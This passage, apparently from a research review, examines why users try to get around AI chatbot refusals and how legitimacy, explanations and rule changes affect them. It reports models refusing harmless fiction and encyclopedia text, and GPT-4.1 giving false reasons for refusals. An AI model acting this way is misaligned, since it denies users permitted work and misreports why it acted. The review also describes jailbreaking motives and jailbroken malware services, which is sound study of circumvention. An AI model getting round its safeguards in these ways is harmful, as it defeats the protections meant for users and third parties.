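Zheng and colleagues conclude almost the opposite. They report that purpose explained only 0.04% of the variation in appropriateness, and that people with a harmful purpose reacted worse to being refused. The percentage is so low because a harmful purpose made refusals seem more appropriate and full answers less so, and these effects nearly cancel in an overall average. Zheng and colleagues base the second conclusion on individual coefficients from a model that also includes a variable for whether the response suited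 the purpose. In this experiment, the purpose and type of response completely determine that variable, so the individual coefficients can't be estimated, although their sums can. The gaps in the previous paragraph are differences between those sums.

Even when the user had a harmful purpose, participants rated a full answer about 1.7 points more appropriate than a flat refusal. The requests help explain this. In one, a person writing a misleading advertisement for a fad diet asks about the benefits of a balanced diet. The researchers had also checked that no response contained anything harmful. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how people would judge a refusal to help with malware or a pathogen.

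Participants were also role-playing. Someone told to imagine wanting information for blackmail had no real plan to blackmail anyone, and the researchers couldn't confirm that everyone stayed in role.

### When reasons stop helping

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether explaining refusals still helps when refusals become common. In February 2026 they showed 599 American adults 18 questions with answers from an AI system, some right and some deliberately wrong. For one group the system never refused. For the others it refused two or four questions, with or without a reason. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

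| Refusals out of 18 | Satisfaction without a reason | Satisfaction with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The increase was clear when refusals were rare, but could easily be due to chance when they were frequent. Even the better score was low. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with wrong answers, even though they rated the wrong answers less accurate than the right ones. Refusing some questions also did not make people think the system's other answers were more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

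The explanations may have lost their effect through repetition. The system had only two stock reasons, so participants who saw four refusals read each reason twice. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, each person saw an explained refusal once, with a reason written for that request, and it helped even though half of the responses they saw withheld something. Voters in Pasch's data also slightly favored refusals whose wording stayed close to the prompt. If repetition is the problem, a provider could do better by varying and tailoring its reasons, but if the problem is how often users are refused, it would have to refuse less often.

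The experiment's refusal rates, 11% and 22%, are far higher than those in the public chat logs, where at most 2.5% of replies were refusals. Most users are therefore closer to the 11% group, for whom reasons helped. A biology teacher using Fable 5 at its launch was worse off than either group.

The two stock reasons were that the system couldn't find enough relevant information and that it had found conflicting information. Both expressed uncertainty, not policy, so the result may not apply to restrictions. Pasch found that people accept inability more readily than disapproval, which suggests that a policy reason would help less. Sittenthaler and colleagues' apartment study also suggests this, since the landlord who explained himself provoked almost as much reactance as the one who hung up. But a user who agrees with a policy might accept it more readily than an admission that the system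 doesn't know.

The kind of reason given for a refusal probably matters too. Li and colleagues argue that a reason assigns blame. Citing a lack of ability blames the model, citing a rule blames the company, and calling the request unethical blames the user. Most models they tested did the last of these. Pasch counted rule-based and moral refusals together, so we can't tell from the votes whether people would mind "our policy doesn't allow this" less than "this is wrong". They quite likely would when their purpose is innocent, because a moral refusal then accuses them of something they didn't intend.

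A gentler tone can reduce resistance. In *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), 158 people imagined making an unwise choice, such as eating a burger and fries while on a diet, and then read a chatbot's reaction. Blunt instructions produced more reactance and less intention to follow the advice than polite suggestions did, although people found the polite chatbot dull. Participants were free to ignore this advice, whereas a refusal takes the option away.

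Cox and colleagues also cite an older study of people turning down requests from friends. Softer wording made the refusals seem more polite, but it did not necessarily stop the friends from asking again. Softer wording could similarly make a chatbot's refusals more pleasant without making them more effective.

### Refusals in mental health conversations

People who turn to a chatbot in distress have more at stake than people judging sample answers. In August 2025, *Beyond the Single Turn* surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. Thirteen of the users had experienced a refusal. Both groups read examples of refusals and rated their psychological effect on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful.

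Professionals gave an average rating of 4.07 and users 3.64, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4. Ratings varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 1.70 and 1.92. The difference between the groups is small by comparison, and with so few people it could easily be due to chance. The examples came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences, so they probably made refusals look worse than they usually are.

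Participants expected refusals to do more good over days or months (4.07) than in the first few hours (3.49). Someone who feels rejected by a refusal may still call a therapist the following week. If the participants' predictions are right, a satisfaction rating collected right after a refusal, as in the experiments by Zheng and Nahar and their colleagues, could understate how acceptable people eventually find it. But nobody followed users to test these predictions.

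The researchers then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. The resulting recommendations include telling people in advance what the chatbot won't discuss, working out a person's intention with them before refusing, and continuing to support them after a refusal. These are mostly requests for a better procedure, and they closely match what Tyler found people want from courts and police. The match isn't entirely independent evidence, because the researchers asked interviewees for their views on six recommendations drawn from the survey.

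### Whether fair treatment changes behavior

Kireyev found that refusals make some users leave the conversation, but users who leave don't necessarily respect the rule. The best evidence on whether fairness makes people respect rules comes from cases where social media companies took down users' posts.

*Social media governance* (Tyler, Katsaros and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies, conducted with Facebook's permission, of users whose posts Facebook had removed for breaking its rules. In both studies, the results supported the idea that users who considered the enforcement procedure fair were less likely to have another post removed later.

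The Twitter survey found the same pattern, with a beta of −0.05. If that coefficient is standardized, as the term usually implies, a person whose sense of fair treatment was one standard deviation higher scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on reoffending. If, hypothetically, 30% of users reoffended, the difference would be about 2 percentage points. That could still prevent many violations on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, but it is much too small for fairness to be the main reason people obey or break the rules.

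Fair treatment may not have caused even this difference, because both studies compared people who felt fairly treated with people who didn't. A user who thinks a rule is nonsense may call the procedure unfair and also break the rule again, and a fairer procedure wouldn't change either response. Users who left the platform in anger can't reoffend there and are unlikely to fill in its survey. The two studies are more useful than the attitude experiments because they record what people did, but neither shows what would happen if a company started treating people more fairly.

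Perceived fairness also depends on the offense and on who enforces the rule. In *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media*, Cai and Naderi (2024) ran an experiment with 200 American users of Reddit and Twitter. Participants saw punishment for illegal content as fairer when it came from a company's moderators than from volunteers. They saw restorative measures, which aim to repair harm instead of punishing, as fairer for content that broke a rule but not the law.

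AI providers are companies, so users may accept firm treatment when a request is clearly illegal. A gentler response would suit borderline requests, which probably include most mistaken refusals. This inference is based on attitudes toward another kind of service, and Cai and Naderi didn't measure whether anyone broke the rules again.

A chatbot's refusal also leaves the user without the answer she wanted, whereas a person whose post Facebook has removed has already said what she wanted to say, and the company hopes she will post differently next time. In the formula, fair treatment may raise m, the felt obligation to respect the rule, by the same amount in both cases. But m has to outweigh b, the value of the blocked output, and a courteous refusal doesn't lower b for the chatbot user.

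### An experiment that would test legitimacy

None of these studies varied how legitimate an AI restriction seemed and then counted attempts to get around it. Zheng and Nahar and their colleagues randomly assigned the refusals but measured only opinions. The Facebook and Twitter studies measured behavior but couldn't randomly assign whether people felt fairly treated. An experiment that varies perceived legitimacy and measures circumvention is feasible, as long as the restriction is harmless.

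Participants could write a short story with a chatbot that helps with everything except the final paragraph. Few people have an opinion about such a rule in advance, evading it hurts nobody, and participants would have some reason to want the paragraph. Everyone would receive the same payment whether or not they got the paragraph. After the first refusal, the chatbot would grant a fixed share of further requests at random, so that the chance of success, s, stayed the same for everyone.

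The researchers would then randomly vary three things:

- **Reason.** Half the participants learn that a panel of users heard arguments for and against the rule, voted for it, and gave a reason. The other half learn that an employee chose it without giving one. To keep both statements true, a panel and an employee could each choose from the same list of rules, and the experiment would use a rule that both had picked.
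- **Notice.** Half learn about the rule before they start, and the rest discover it when the chatbot refuses.
- **Appeal.** Half can object to the rule, and a person answers them after the session. The delay is important, because a successful appeal during the session would give people the paragraph and so raise a, the value of the permitted alternative, as well as m.

The main outcome is the share of participants who try again after the first refusal, whether by resending, rewording or jailbreaking. The researchers would have to follow each person across new chats. They could also put a second chatbot without the rule in the same window to detect people who switch models. Another group that gets the paragraph straight away would show how often people ask for another version when they haven't been refused. Questions about legitimacy should come at the end, because asking them earlier would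 draw attention to the rule.

Randomly assigning users to hear different explanations of the rule would address the problem of neutralization. If the groups then differed in how often they tried again, excuses made up afterwards couldn't be the cause.

The experiment would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of people who try again from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each side of a comparison needs roughly

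n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

participants. In the chat logs, users tried again in the same conversation after about 10% of refusals. If a more legitimate rule halved that to 5%, about 430 people on each side would be enough. But if the effect were as small as the association on Twitter, the share would fall only to about 8.5%, and each side would need about 5,900. Because every participant counts toward all three comparisons, the total would be about 12,000 and not three times that.

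The ratings of legitimacy would help interpret the result. If the vote and the appeal led people to rate the rule as more legitimate but they tried again just as often, legitimacy would matter little for this kind of request. If they tried again less often without rating the rule as more legitimate, something else must have changed their behavior, such as a suspicion that someone was watching. If neither changed, the question would remain open, because the experiment would have failed to make the rule seem more legitimate.

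Most participants care little about a story's last paragraph, so the result would apply to ordinary users with mild requests and might not hold for someone who badly wants the output. A provider could test more realistic cases by varying the reasons its product gives for refusing. Kireyev points out that experiments with refusals are hard to justify when they require a company to answer risky prompts it would normally turn down. Varying only the reason avoids this problem, because the model would still refuse every user it refuses now.

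## What people who jailbreak say about their reasons

People who jailbreak chatbots as a hobby or a job mostly say they do it out of curiosity or for fun. Complaints about the restrictions themselves are more prominent in forums for AI companions and for models that people run on their own computers. Making the rules fairer, either by forbidding less or by explaining them better and hearing appeals, might satisfy some of the people who complain, if they mean what they say. It would do little to stop people who jailbreak out of curiosity or for fun.

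### Interviews with early jailbreakers

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) give the most detailed account in *Summon a demon and bind it*. They interviewed 28 people by video call in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. They started with the most active people in public discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The participants included a game designer, a penetration tester and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men, partly because only four of the twelve non-male people the researchers approached agreed to an interview.

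The researchers used a method called grounded theory. They labeled more than 2,000 passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels until a general account emerged, rather than starting with a list of motives to test. They give only rough counts, in which "most" means more than 14 of the 28 people and "many" means 7 to 13.

Most participants did it just for fun. One asked, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Curiosity about what the models could do was also a strong motive. Many participants worried about the harm that AI might cause, and some of them wanted to show that companies didn't have their models under control. Many also mentioned the attention they got from people online, and a few attacked models for a living.

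Resentment of refusals is not among the main motives. The researchers' first set of labels included "censorship" and "unwanted safety", but neither became a motive in the final account. Resentment could still be common among jailbreakers. The researchers looked for people who demonstrated jailbreaks in public, so they would have missed someone who quietly gets round a refusal while writing a story.

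### Curiosity, play and status

People who jailbreak for fun may have no use for the forbidden answer. Inie and colleagues' participants described games in which they tried to make a model suggest crimes or explain how to raise the dead. Most of the non-professionals still spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attempt. A better explanation of the restrictions wouldn't make the game less fun, and if the company lifted one restriction, players could pick another.

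Grosse and Ebert found that both very recent and very long-term chatbot users were more likely than others to have tried to get round a refusal, so novelty is probably not the only attraction.

*RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) found similar behavior in South Korea. Its 609 test prompts are based on social chatbot conversations that users had posted on a Reddit-like forum. Some users were testing the chatbot or playing games with it, while others tried to start sexual exchanges or "tame" it. The researchers chose conversations that showed testing or gaming, so the collection can't show how common those motives are.

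People can also gain status by jailbreaking. The founder of a website for sharing jailbreaks told Fortune (2023) that getting a forbidden answer felt like unlocking the next level of a video game. Visitors to his site voted on which jailbreaks worked best. Only one of Inie and colleagues' participants recalled being criticized for sharing jailbreaks, and only once.

A fairer rule wouldn't remove this motive, because people get the credit for doing something difficult. But they can get some of the same attention without breaking a rule. One participant reached about 100,000 people with a pop song that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*.

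### Blocked writing and professional work

People who want a romance or a horror story have a stronger interest in the output. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) studied Character.AI, a site where users create fictional characters and chat with them, by analyzing 2,078 Reddit posts and 2,468 character descriptions. Users complained far more often about too little sexual content than about too much. The filter sometimes cut off a reply halfway, and one user said it now blocked even cuddling and kissing.

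Some users asked the forum how to get around the filter, and others showed off their results and received praise. A person may therefore start jailbreaking because the filter blocked a story, and continue partly for the status.

*Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) examined 3,292 posts from 24 Reddit communities, written between 2017 and 2025 by 2,817 people who described romantic or sexual relationships with chatbots. About 26% of the posts were about the platforms' rules and moderation. People were often unsure what the filter allowed, and several complained that they couldn't reach anyone at the company. Others were disappointed that a paid subscription didn't restore the intimacy they had lost.

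Tyler's research would predict some of these complaints, since they concern clear rules and the chance to be heard. Better procedures might calm some users, but many posts asked for or recommended platforms with looser filters, which suggests these users mainly wanted the content back. Allowing that content would remove their reason to circumvent the filter. It wouldn't please everyone, because some users in Kieserman and colleagues' study were distressed when characters turned sexual without being asked. Character.AI also had many users under 18 at the time.

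Professional writers have similar complaints. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), a study of comedians who tried writing with language models, seven participants objected that the models wouldn't help with sexually suggestive, dark or offensive material. One explained that writers often start with bad or offensive drafts and improve them, but a filter stops them at the first draft. Another wanted performers to control the filter. It isn't clear that any of the comedians tried to get round the filters.

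A narrower rule or verified access would remove the motive to jailbreak for the comedians and for the security specialists whose work Fable 5 blocked. Neither would affect people who attack models professionally, because their job is to find failures under any rules. Some hobbyists hope to join them, including one of Inie and colleagues' participants, who said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

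### Objections to corporate and political control

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit community for people who run AI models on their own computers. Members called the safety filters on commercial models "paternalistic" and compared a restricted model to a dull knife. They wanted to set their own standards, and some used models with the refusals removed for horror stories or erotic role-play. Some also thought large companies used safety regulation to keep out competitors.

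This is the clearest objection to legitimacy in any of these studies, because it disputes a company's right to decide what users may ask. Giving users control of the filter might satisfy someone who holds this view, but explanations and appeals probably would not, since the company would still be deciding.

Even then, many members would have other reasons to run their own models. They wanted privacy, and they wanted to avoid unannounced updates that broke their work. One calculated that a large job cost $20 in electricity at home but $400 through the cheapest commercial service. Lee and colleagues chose the most discussed threads, and a single researcher coded them, so the study shows the range of opinions better than it shows how common each one is.

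Some social media users jailbreak for political reasons, to try to expose accounts they suspect are AI propaganda bots. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) presents this as a form of civic resistance. These users aren't responding to refusals, so a chatbot company's refusal policy doesn't affect their motive.

### Intent to harm

Criminals rarely explain their reasons to researchers, but some advertise their services. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) describes a chatbot marketed directly to cybercriminals, with five subscription tiers. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes another service that can write malware and is marketed as an alternative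 to jailbreaking ChatGPT and Claude.

A fairer rule wouldn't discourage these sellers, because any defensible rule would still forbid the malware. If anything, they profit from the restrictions, since customers would have less reason to pay them if an ordinary chatbot gave the same help.

It is harder to say how common harmful intent is. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used models with their refusals removed, and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. This figure is a share of applications rather than users, and a malicious application could have anywhere from no users to thousands.

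Using a cybercrime forum doesn't prove criminal intent either. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (2026) cites earlier research in which most forum users committed minor offenses or no crime. Malware sellers and horror writers both speak of "uncensored" models, so the term doesn't show what someone wants the model for.

### "Nobody is hurt" and other familiar arguments

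Many of these arguments match the neutralizations that Sykes and Matza described, and some resemble justifications for piracy. The claim that nobody is hurt, for example, is a denial of injury. One participant in Inie and colleagues' study said of a rude answer that only the user sees, "who cares, right?" Members of r/LocalLLaMA defended erotic role-play as safer than conventional pornography.

The argument that nobody is harmed is often more convincing for AI than for piracy. A pirated film may cost someone a sale, whereas a private story about invented adults usually has no victim. But the argument fails when the output shows a real person. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined a community on the anonymous forum 4chan that makes fake sexual images with AI, and found that the specialized models its members shared overwhelmingly targeted female celebrities.

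Others justify jailbreaking by condemning the people who make the rules. Character.AI users complained that the filter blocked mild affection while characters still made degrading remarks about gender and disability. The claim on r/LocalLLaMA that there will always be bad actors, whatever models are available, resembles film pirates' argument that the film is online anyway. People who say they jailbreak to warn the public appeal to a higher loyalty.

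Some of these arguments are good, but that doesn't settle whether they cause anyone to jailbreak, since people can use a true claim as an excuse or sincerely act on a false one. Criminologists face the same question about ordinary crime. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites a review of five decades of research, which found that neutralizations were common among offenders but that researchers still disputed whether they cause crime.

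People may also learn their justifications from one another. The sociologist Edwin Sutherland argued in 1947 that offenders learn rationalizations along with the rest of criminal behavior, as *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) notes. A newcomer to a forum could pick up a jailbreak and a complaint about censorship from the same thread. A hundred posts repeating the same complaint are therefore weaker evidence than the same complaint from a hundred people who reached it independently.

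### Who speaks, and who doesn't

Participants in Inie and colleagues' study said they had no interest in causing harm or breaking the law. The researchers acknowledge that people were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. They also define the activity they studied, which they call red teaming, as non-malicious, so the finding partly follows from the definition. One interviewee later joined the team that analyzed the transcripts. His knowledge of the community probably helped the analysis, but he may also have been inclined to see the community's motives favorably.

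Forum posts avoid some of these problems because nobody is writing for an interviewer, but *Me and My Bot* (2026) points out that a community's norms shape what its members write. In a forum that praises people for beating the filter, a member who thinks the filter is reasonable may keep quiet.

Forums also attract people who care enough to post. In the British survey, people who had tried to get round a refusal were about as likely to want information as fun, a more practical mix of motives than in the interviews. Some communities can no longer be studied directly. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that Reddit banned its ChatGPT jailbreaking forum in December 2025.

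### Telling a cause from an excuse

If a contested rule is lifted, attempts to get around it will almost certainly fall, because there is nothing left to circumvent. They will fall both among people who objected to the rule and among people who only wanted the output and used the objection as an excuse, so researchers can't use the drop to tell these groups apart. Lifting the rule does identify people who enjoy the challenge, since they will move on to another restriction.

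Two further tests would distinguish the remaining kinds of user. In one, a company could keep the rule but explain it and hear appeals. In the other, researchers could watch what users do when a rule they call fair blocks something they want. The table gives predictions, not findings, about what each kind of user would do if the stated motive is the real one.

| User | Company lifts the rule | Company keeps the rule but improves the procedure | A rule the user calls fair blocks something they want |
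|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to how the company made or applied the rule | Stops | Tries less | Accepts it |
| Objects to what the rule forbids | Stops | Little change | Accepts it |
| Wants the output and uses the objection as an excuse | Stops | Little change | Tries anyway |
| Enjoys the challenge | Picks another restriction | Little change | Tries anyway |

We can judge whether people mean the reasons they give for jailbreaking partly by which restrictions they respect. Someone who objects to filters on adult fiction is acting on his stated principle if he respects a ban on fake sexual images of real people even when he would like to make one. If he gets around both restrictions and has a different complaint about each, he probably isn't acting on that principle.

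An excuse can contribute to jailbreaking if it removes the guilt beforehand, as Sykes and Matza argued excuses can. But someone with several excuses can lose one and rely on the others, so answering a single complaint about the restrictions may change very little.

Timing offers some evidence about motive. Inie and colleagues note that people published ways of making new models fail within hours of each major release, before most users could have developed a grievance against that model. In companion forums, by contrast, Chang and colleagues found that dissatisfaction often followed a perceived tightening of the filter. This suggests that the restriction provoked the complaints, but it doesn't show that people complained because they found it unfair, since a tighter filter also takes away something they enjoyed.

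The posts also record complaints rather than attempts to get around the filter. Users sometimes blamed the filter for dull or short replies that could have had another cause, such as a new version of the model. About 91% of users posted only once, so the researchers couldn't track how each person's views or behavior changed.

A better study would ask people how fair they think a restriction is before they first run into it, then record what they do, including those who accept the refusal. If 40% of those who circumvent a filter call it unfair, and 40% of those who accept it say the same, perceived unfairness would not explain why some people circumvent it and others don't.

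## What users did when companies changed the rules

A rule change is a rough natural experiment because the same users face the old rule and then the new one. Users protested in all four cases below, and in some, people left. It is much less clear whether users also tried harder to get around the new restrictions, because the accounts describe complaints and departures but don't count circumvention attempts.

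| Case | What changed | Notice to users | What the company did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon, April 2021 | A new filter blocked sexual content involving children, and much else by mistake | None | Loosened the filter in August 2021 |
| Replika, February 2023 | The app stopped engaging in erotic role-play | None | Restored it in March for existing users |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 | Announced as it happened | Brought the model back within days |
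| Gemini app, August 2026 | Filters reportedly became stricter | None, according to users | Unclear |

### AI Dungeon's filter

AI Dungeon is an online adventure game in which players type what their characters do and an AI model writes what happens next. *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (Simonite, 2021) reports that the Utah startup Latitude launched the game in December 2019 and got early access to a more powerful OpenAI model the following summer. OpenAI later found that some players were generating sexual stories about children and told Latitude to act immediately.

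Latitude quickly wrote its own, narrower filter instead of adopting OpenAI's, which would have blocked ordinary sex and fantasy violence. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* describes the result as rushed and "poorly executed". Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* dates the first test to April 26, 2021. Latitude acknowledged that players had no warning in a statement quoted in Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*.

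Much of the anger was about how Latitude enforced the rule. Some players complained that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without triggering a warning, according to the copy of Simonite's article in the AI Incident Database. Others objected that staff would read private erotic stories that involved only adults. The software also banned people automatically, sometimes for passages that the AI had written. Those players could truthfully say "I wasn't responsible," which is one of the classic neutralizations.

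Some players moved to rivals such as NovelAI or ran KoboldAI, an open-source alternative, on their own computers. In August 2021, Latitude stopped reading private stories and reached a new agreement with OpenAI. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* explains that the game stopped blocking players whose text triggered OpenAI's filter and instead sent their requests to one of Latitude's own models, which replied more slowly.

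Latitude now promises in the AI Dungeon guidebook never to moderate unpublished single-player stories. The AI still has limits meant to stop it writing material that promotes the sexual exploitation of children, but players face no penalty when the AI reaches those limits. Latitude therefore kept the rule that started the dispute but dropped most of the enforcement players had objected to.

### Losing a companion

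In early 2023, Replika, an app in which people talk to an AI companion, abruptly stopped engaging in erotic role-play. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarizes an earlier case study in which users described the change as equivalent to their companion's death. They felt betrayed and argued about whether the company or the user should control the relationship.

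In March the company restored erotic role-play for users who had joined before February 1. People who signed up in late January and early February were probably much alike, since nobody knew the date would matter. Comparing how often each group tried to get round the filter that spring, and how many people in each left, would have shown fairly well what the restriction did, but only the company has the records to do this.

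On August 6 and 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. It withdrew the model again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice.

OpenAI had taken away GPT-4o rather than forbidden a kind of content, so the protesters had no restriction to get around by rewording their prompts. They could leave or complain. Lai found few posts about moving to another service, and suggests that many people thought their companion existed only on GPT-4o. One user wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

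Lai analyzed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Demands about rights, such as choice and consent, appeared in 16 of the 31 posts (52%) that used words like "forced" or "imposed", compared with about 15% of the rest. Posts that used milder terms to describe losing a choice were no more likely than average to include such demands.

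Lai reads this as a sign of reactance but cautions that 31 posts are too few to be sure. Another difficulty is that someone who writes that a change was "forced" on her is already complaining about control, so it isn't surprising that she also mentions choice or consent. The posts are better evidence of what people were angry about than of why their anger turned into a campaign.

OpenAI's users have also complained about content restrictions. In *New content filters are crippling creative writting and narrative role-playing*, a thread on the company's forum, one person said ChatGPT refused to continue a romance because the characters held hands. AI Dungeon users made the same kind of complaint. Replika falls between the two kinds of change, since restricting content also altered a companion that people felt they knew. Counting all these complaints as opposition to content rules would greatly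 overstate how many people reject such rules.

### Gemini's filters

The evidence that Google tightened its Gemini app in August 2026 is thin. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) reports that after an update around August 26, the app refused harmless fiction and a question about converting a document. It also says the app's rating on Google's store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars. But the site exists to document AI's faults, and the article, dated September 8, describes a forum post from the following day.

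Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) mentions no change to the filters, but a promotional roundup probably wouldn't. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* already rule out erotic content and gratuitous violence, including in fiction, while allowing for artistic context. Google could therefore have made the app much stricter without changing its published policy. A novelist whose stabbing scene was accepted in July and later refused would still feel that the rules had changed.

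Users were unhappy by the autumn. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reports a poll by the website Android Authority in which more than 60% of over 1,200 voters said Gemini had got worse in recent months. However, the complaints that prompted the poll were about misunderstandings and poor performance, so the result is weak evidence of how users felt about filters. Google had also just reduced the models available to non-subscribers, starting on October 9 according to its help page *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*.

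An earlier change to another Google product is better documented. Around March 11, 2026, users of Google AI Studio, a site for trying out Gemini models, noticed that its filter had started deleting whole responses instead of just cutting them off at the point that triggered it. In *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users said the company had asked them for examples. They supplied screenshots and examples, including one in which a baby eating ice cream had set off the filter, then waited about two weeks without an explanation.

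Some users began sharing ways around the filter. Others cut back on their use, including one who went from three or four hours a day to about one. Months later, a user who described his requests as harmless wrote, "I spend all my energy trying to bypass this ridiculous filter." He kept trying even though blocked requests counted toward his daily quota.

This is the most direct evidence in the four cases that seeing a filter as mistaken can lead people to circumvent it. The posters first tried to get the mistake corrected, and several turned to workarounds or other services when nobody answered. But they also badly wanted to finish their projects. A prompt reply from Google might have calmed them without stopping the retries, since only a working filter would have given them their text.

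### Changes that companies don't announce

Users can't easily tell whether a filter has changed or they have just been unlucky. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* tracked changes in moderation in the summer of 2025 by asking models every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics. Encyclopedia articles rarely break a content policy, and in September the models refused between 1.2% (GPT-5) and 3.9% (GPT-4.1) of the pages.

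Refusal rates for some topics changed much more than these averages. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less overall, but it announced neither of these changes. The researchers note that Texas was passing a law against mailing abortion pills that week, but acknowledge that any connection is speculation.

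The percentages exaggerate the changes because the researchers collected only about ten pages per topic. The jump on Israel probably involved around four pages, and the rise on abortion involved two. Chance also affects the results, since a single run can miss a page that the model usually refuses. GPT-4.1 didn't refuse a page on anti-abortion movements in the regular runs, but it refused 75 times when the researchers sent the page 100 more times. They still concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased, because GPT-4.1 refused another page all 100 times and never refused an unrelated control page.

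The models' stated reasons were unreliable too. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in about 70% of its refusals. It gave that reason for refusing to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet it repeated longer articles more than 380 times.

This bears on procedural fairness because users can't tell whether a company applies its rules consistently. A user who gets an answer in August and a refusal in September, with a reason that doesn't hold up, has no published rule to check and nothing definite to appeal. Sending the request again is then a sensible way to find out whether the refusal was deliberate. The researchers suggest that this opacity may damage trust, but they tested models rather than users, so this is still a guess.

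Secret changes also make natural experiments harder to interpret. If a company tightens a filter and updates the model in the same week, users may blame the filter for worse writing that the new model caused. An outside researcher who doesn't know the date of the change can't separate the two effects.

### Where users go when they leave

Switching to another model to get a refused output is circumvention, but the original provider can't see it. If the novelist stops sending her stabbing scene, the provider doesn't know whether she gave up or got it from an unrestricted model. A stricter filter can therefore seem to work better than it does. Suppose 1,000 people regularly resend refused prompts, and 400 of them move to an unrestricted model after the filter tightens. The provider records 40% fewer people resending refused prompts, although just as many people are still getting around its restriction.

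A provider could estimate how many people its refusals drive away by comparing refused users with users who sent similar requests and got answers. If 12% of the refused users didn't come back within a month, compared with 10% of the others, refusals would account for about two percentage points. Some of those people would have lost interest in chatbots or moved to an equally strict competitor, so two points would be a rough upper limit on the share who left for a less strict one.

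Overall user numbers are too coarse to show whether people left over a rule change. Google announced in August 2026 that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. If a million of them left over a filter, the total would fall by only 0.1%, which ordinary growth would hide.

There seems to be no reliable count of how many people use unrestricted models, so it is hard to say how much their use grew in 2026. But models that people can turn into unrestricted ones are widely available. Google says people have downloaded Gemma, its family of models that anyone can run on their own hardware, more than a billion times. Gemma isn't an unrestricted model, and most of those downloads probably had nothing to do with refusals, but Google can't stop anyone who has a copy from modifying it to refuse less.

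*Uncensored Open-weight Models* comes closest to a measurement with its count of GitHub applications, but the count covers only software at one point in time. Measuring growth would require repeating the search every few months.

Download counts can overstate or understate how much people use a model. Automated systems may fetch the same model every day, and an enthusiast may try 20 versions in a weekend. But one person can also download a model once and put it on a website that thousands of people use.

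Downloads also don't show why people wanted the model. Members of r/LocalLLaMA valued privacy and low cost as well as freedom from filters. Even people who say why they left a service often give mixed reasons. One AI Studio user who switched to Claude listed four complaints: a broken input box, the handling of pasted text, the removal of an older Gemini model he preferred, and, last, the filter. Claude also has restrictions, so he was hardly looking for a model without any.

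### Whether looser rules reduce attempts

AI Dungeon is the closest case to a company loosening a rule and people then trying less often to get around it. Latitude, the game's developer, says that players now "rarely have issues with our filters". This is the company's own impression, and it concerns complaints rather than attempts to get around the filters. The angriest players may also have left before the filter improved, which would reduce complaints even if the remaining players felt the same as before.

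In the AI Studio thread, one writer of erotic role-play thought the filter had eased by the summer, perhaps because of the criticism. Others still found it unpredictable. The same writer said he could sometimes get past the filter when it interrupted him, so the milder filter seems to have given him fewer occasions to circumvent it without making him respect it more.

When a company loosens a rule, users will make fewer attempts to get around it whatever they think of the company, so counting attempts to get around a rule the company kept would be more informative. Suppose the company starts allowing adult fiction but still bans fake sexual images of real people. If users now see the company as more reasonable, they should also make fewer attempts to get around the remaining ban.

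Other things change over time, so the company would need a comparison with a similar provider that left its rules alone:

D = (K₂ − K₁) − (R₂ − R₁)

K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of attempts to get around the remaining ban per 1,000 users, before and after the change, and R₁ and R₂ are the same figures for the other company. If attempts fell from 20 to 15 at the first company and from 20 to 18 at the other, D would be −3. Loosening one rule would then seem to have prevented three attempts per 1,000 users to get around another.

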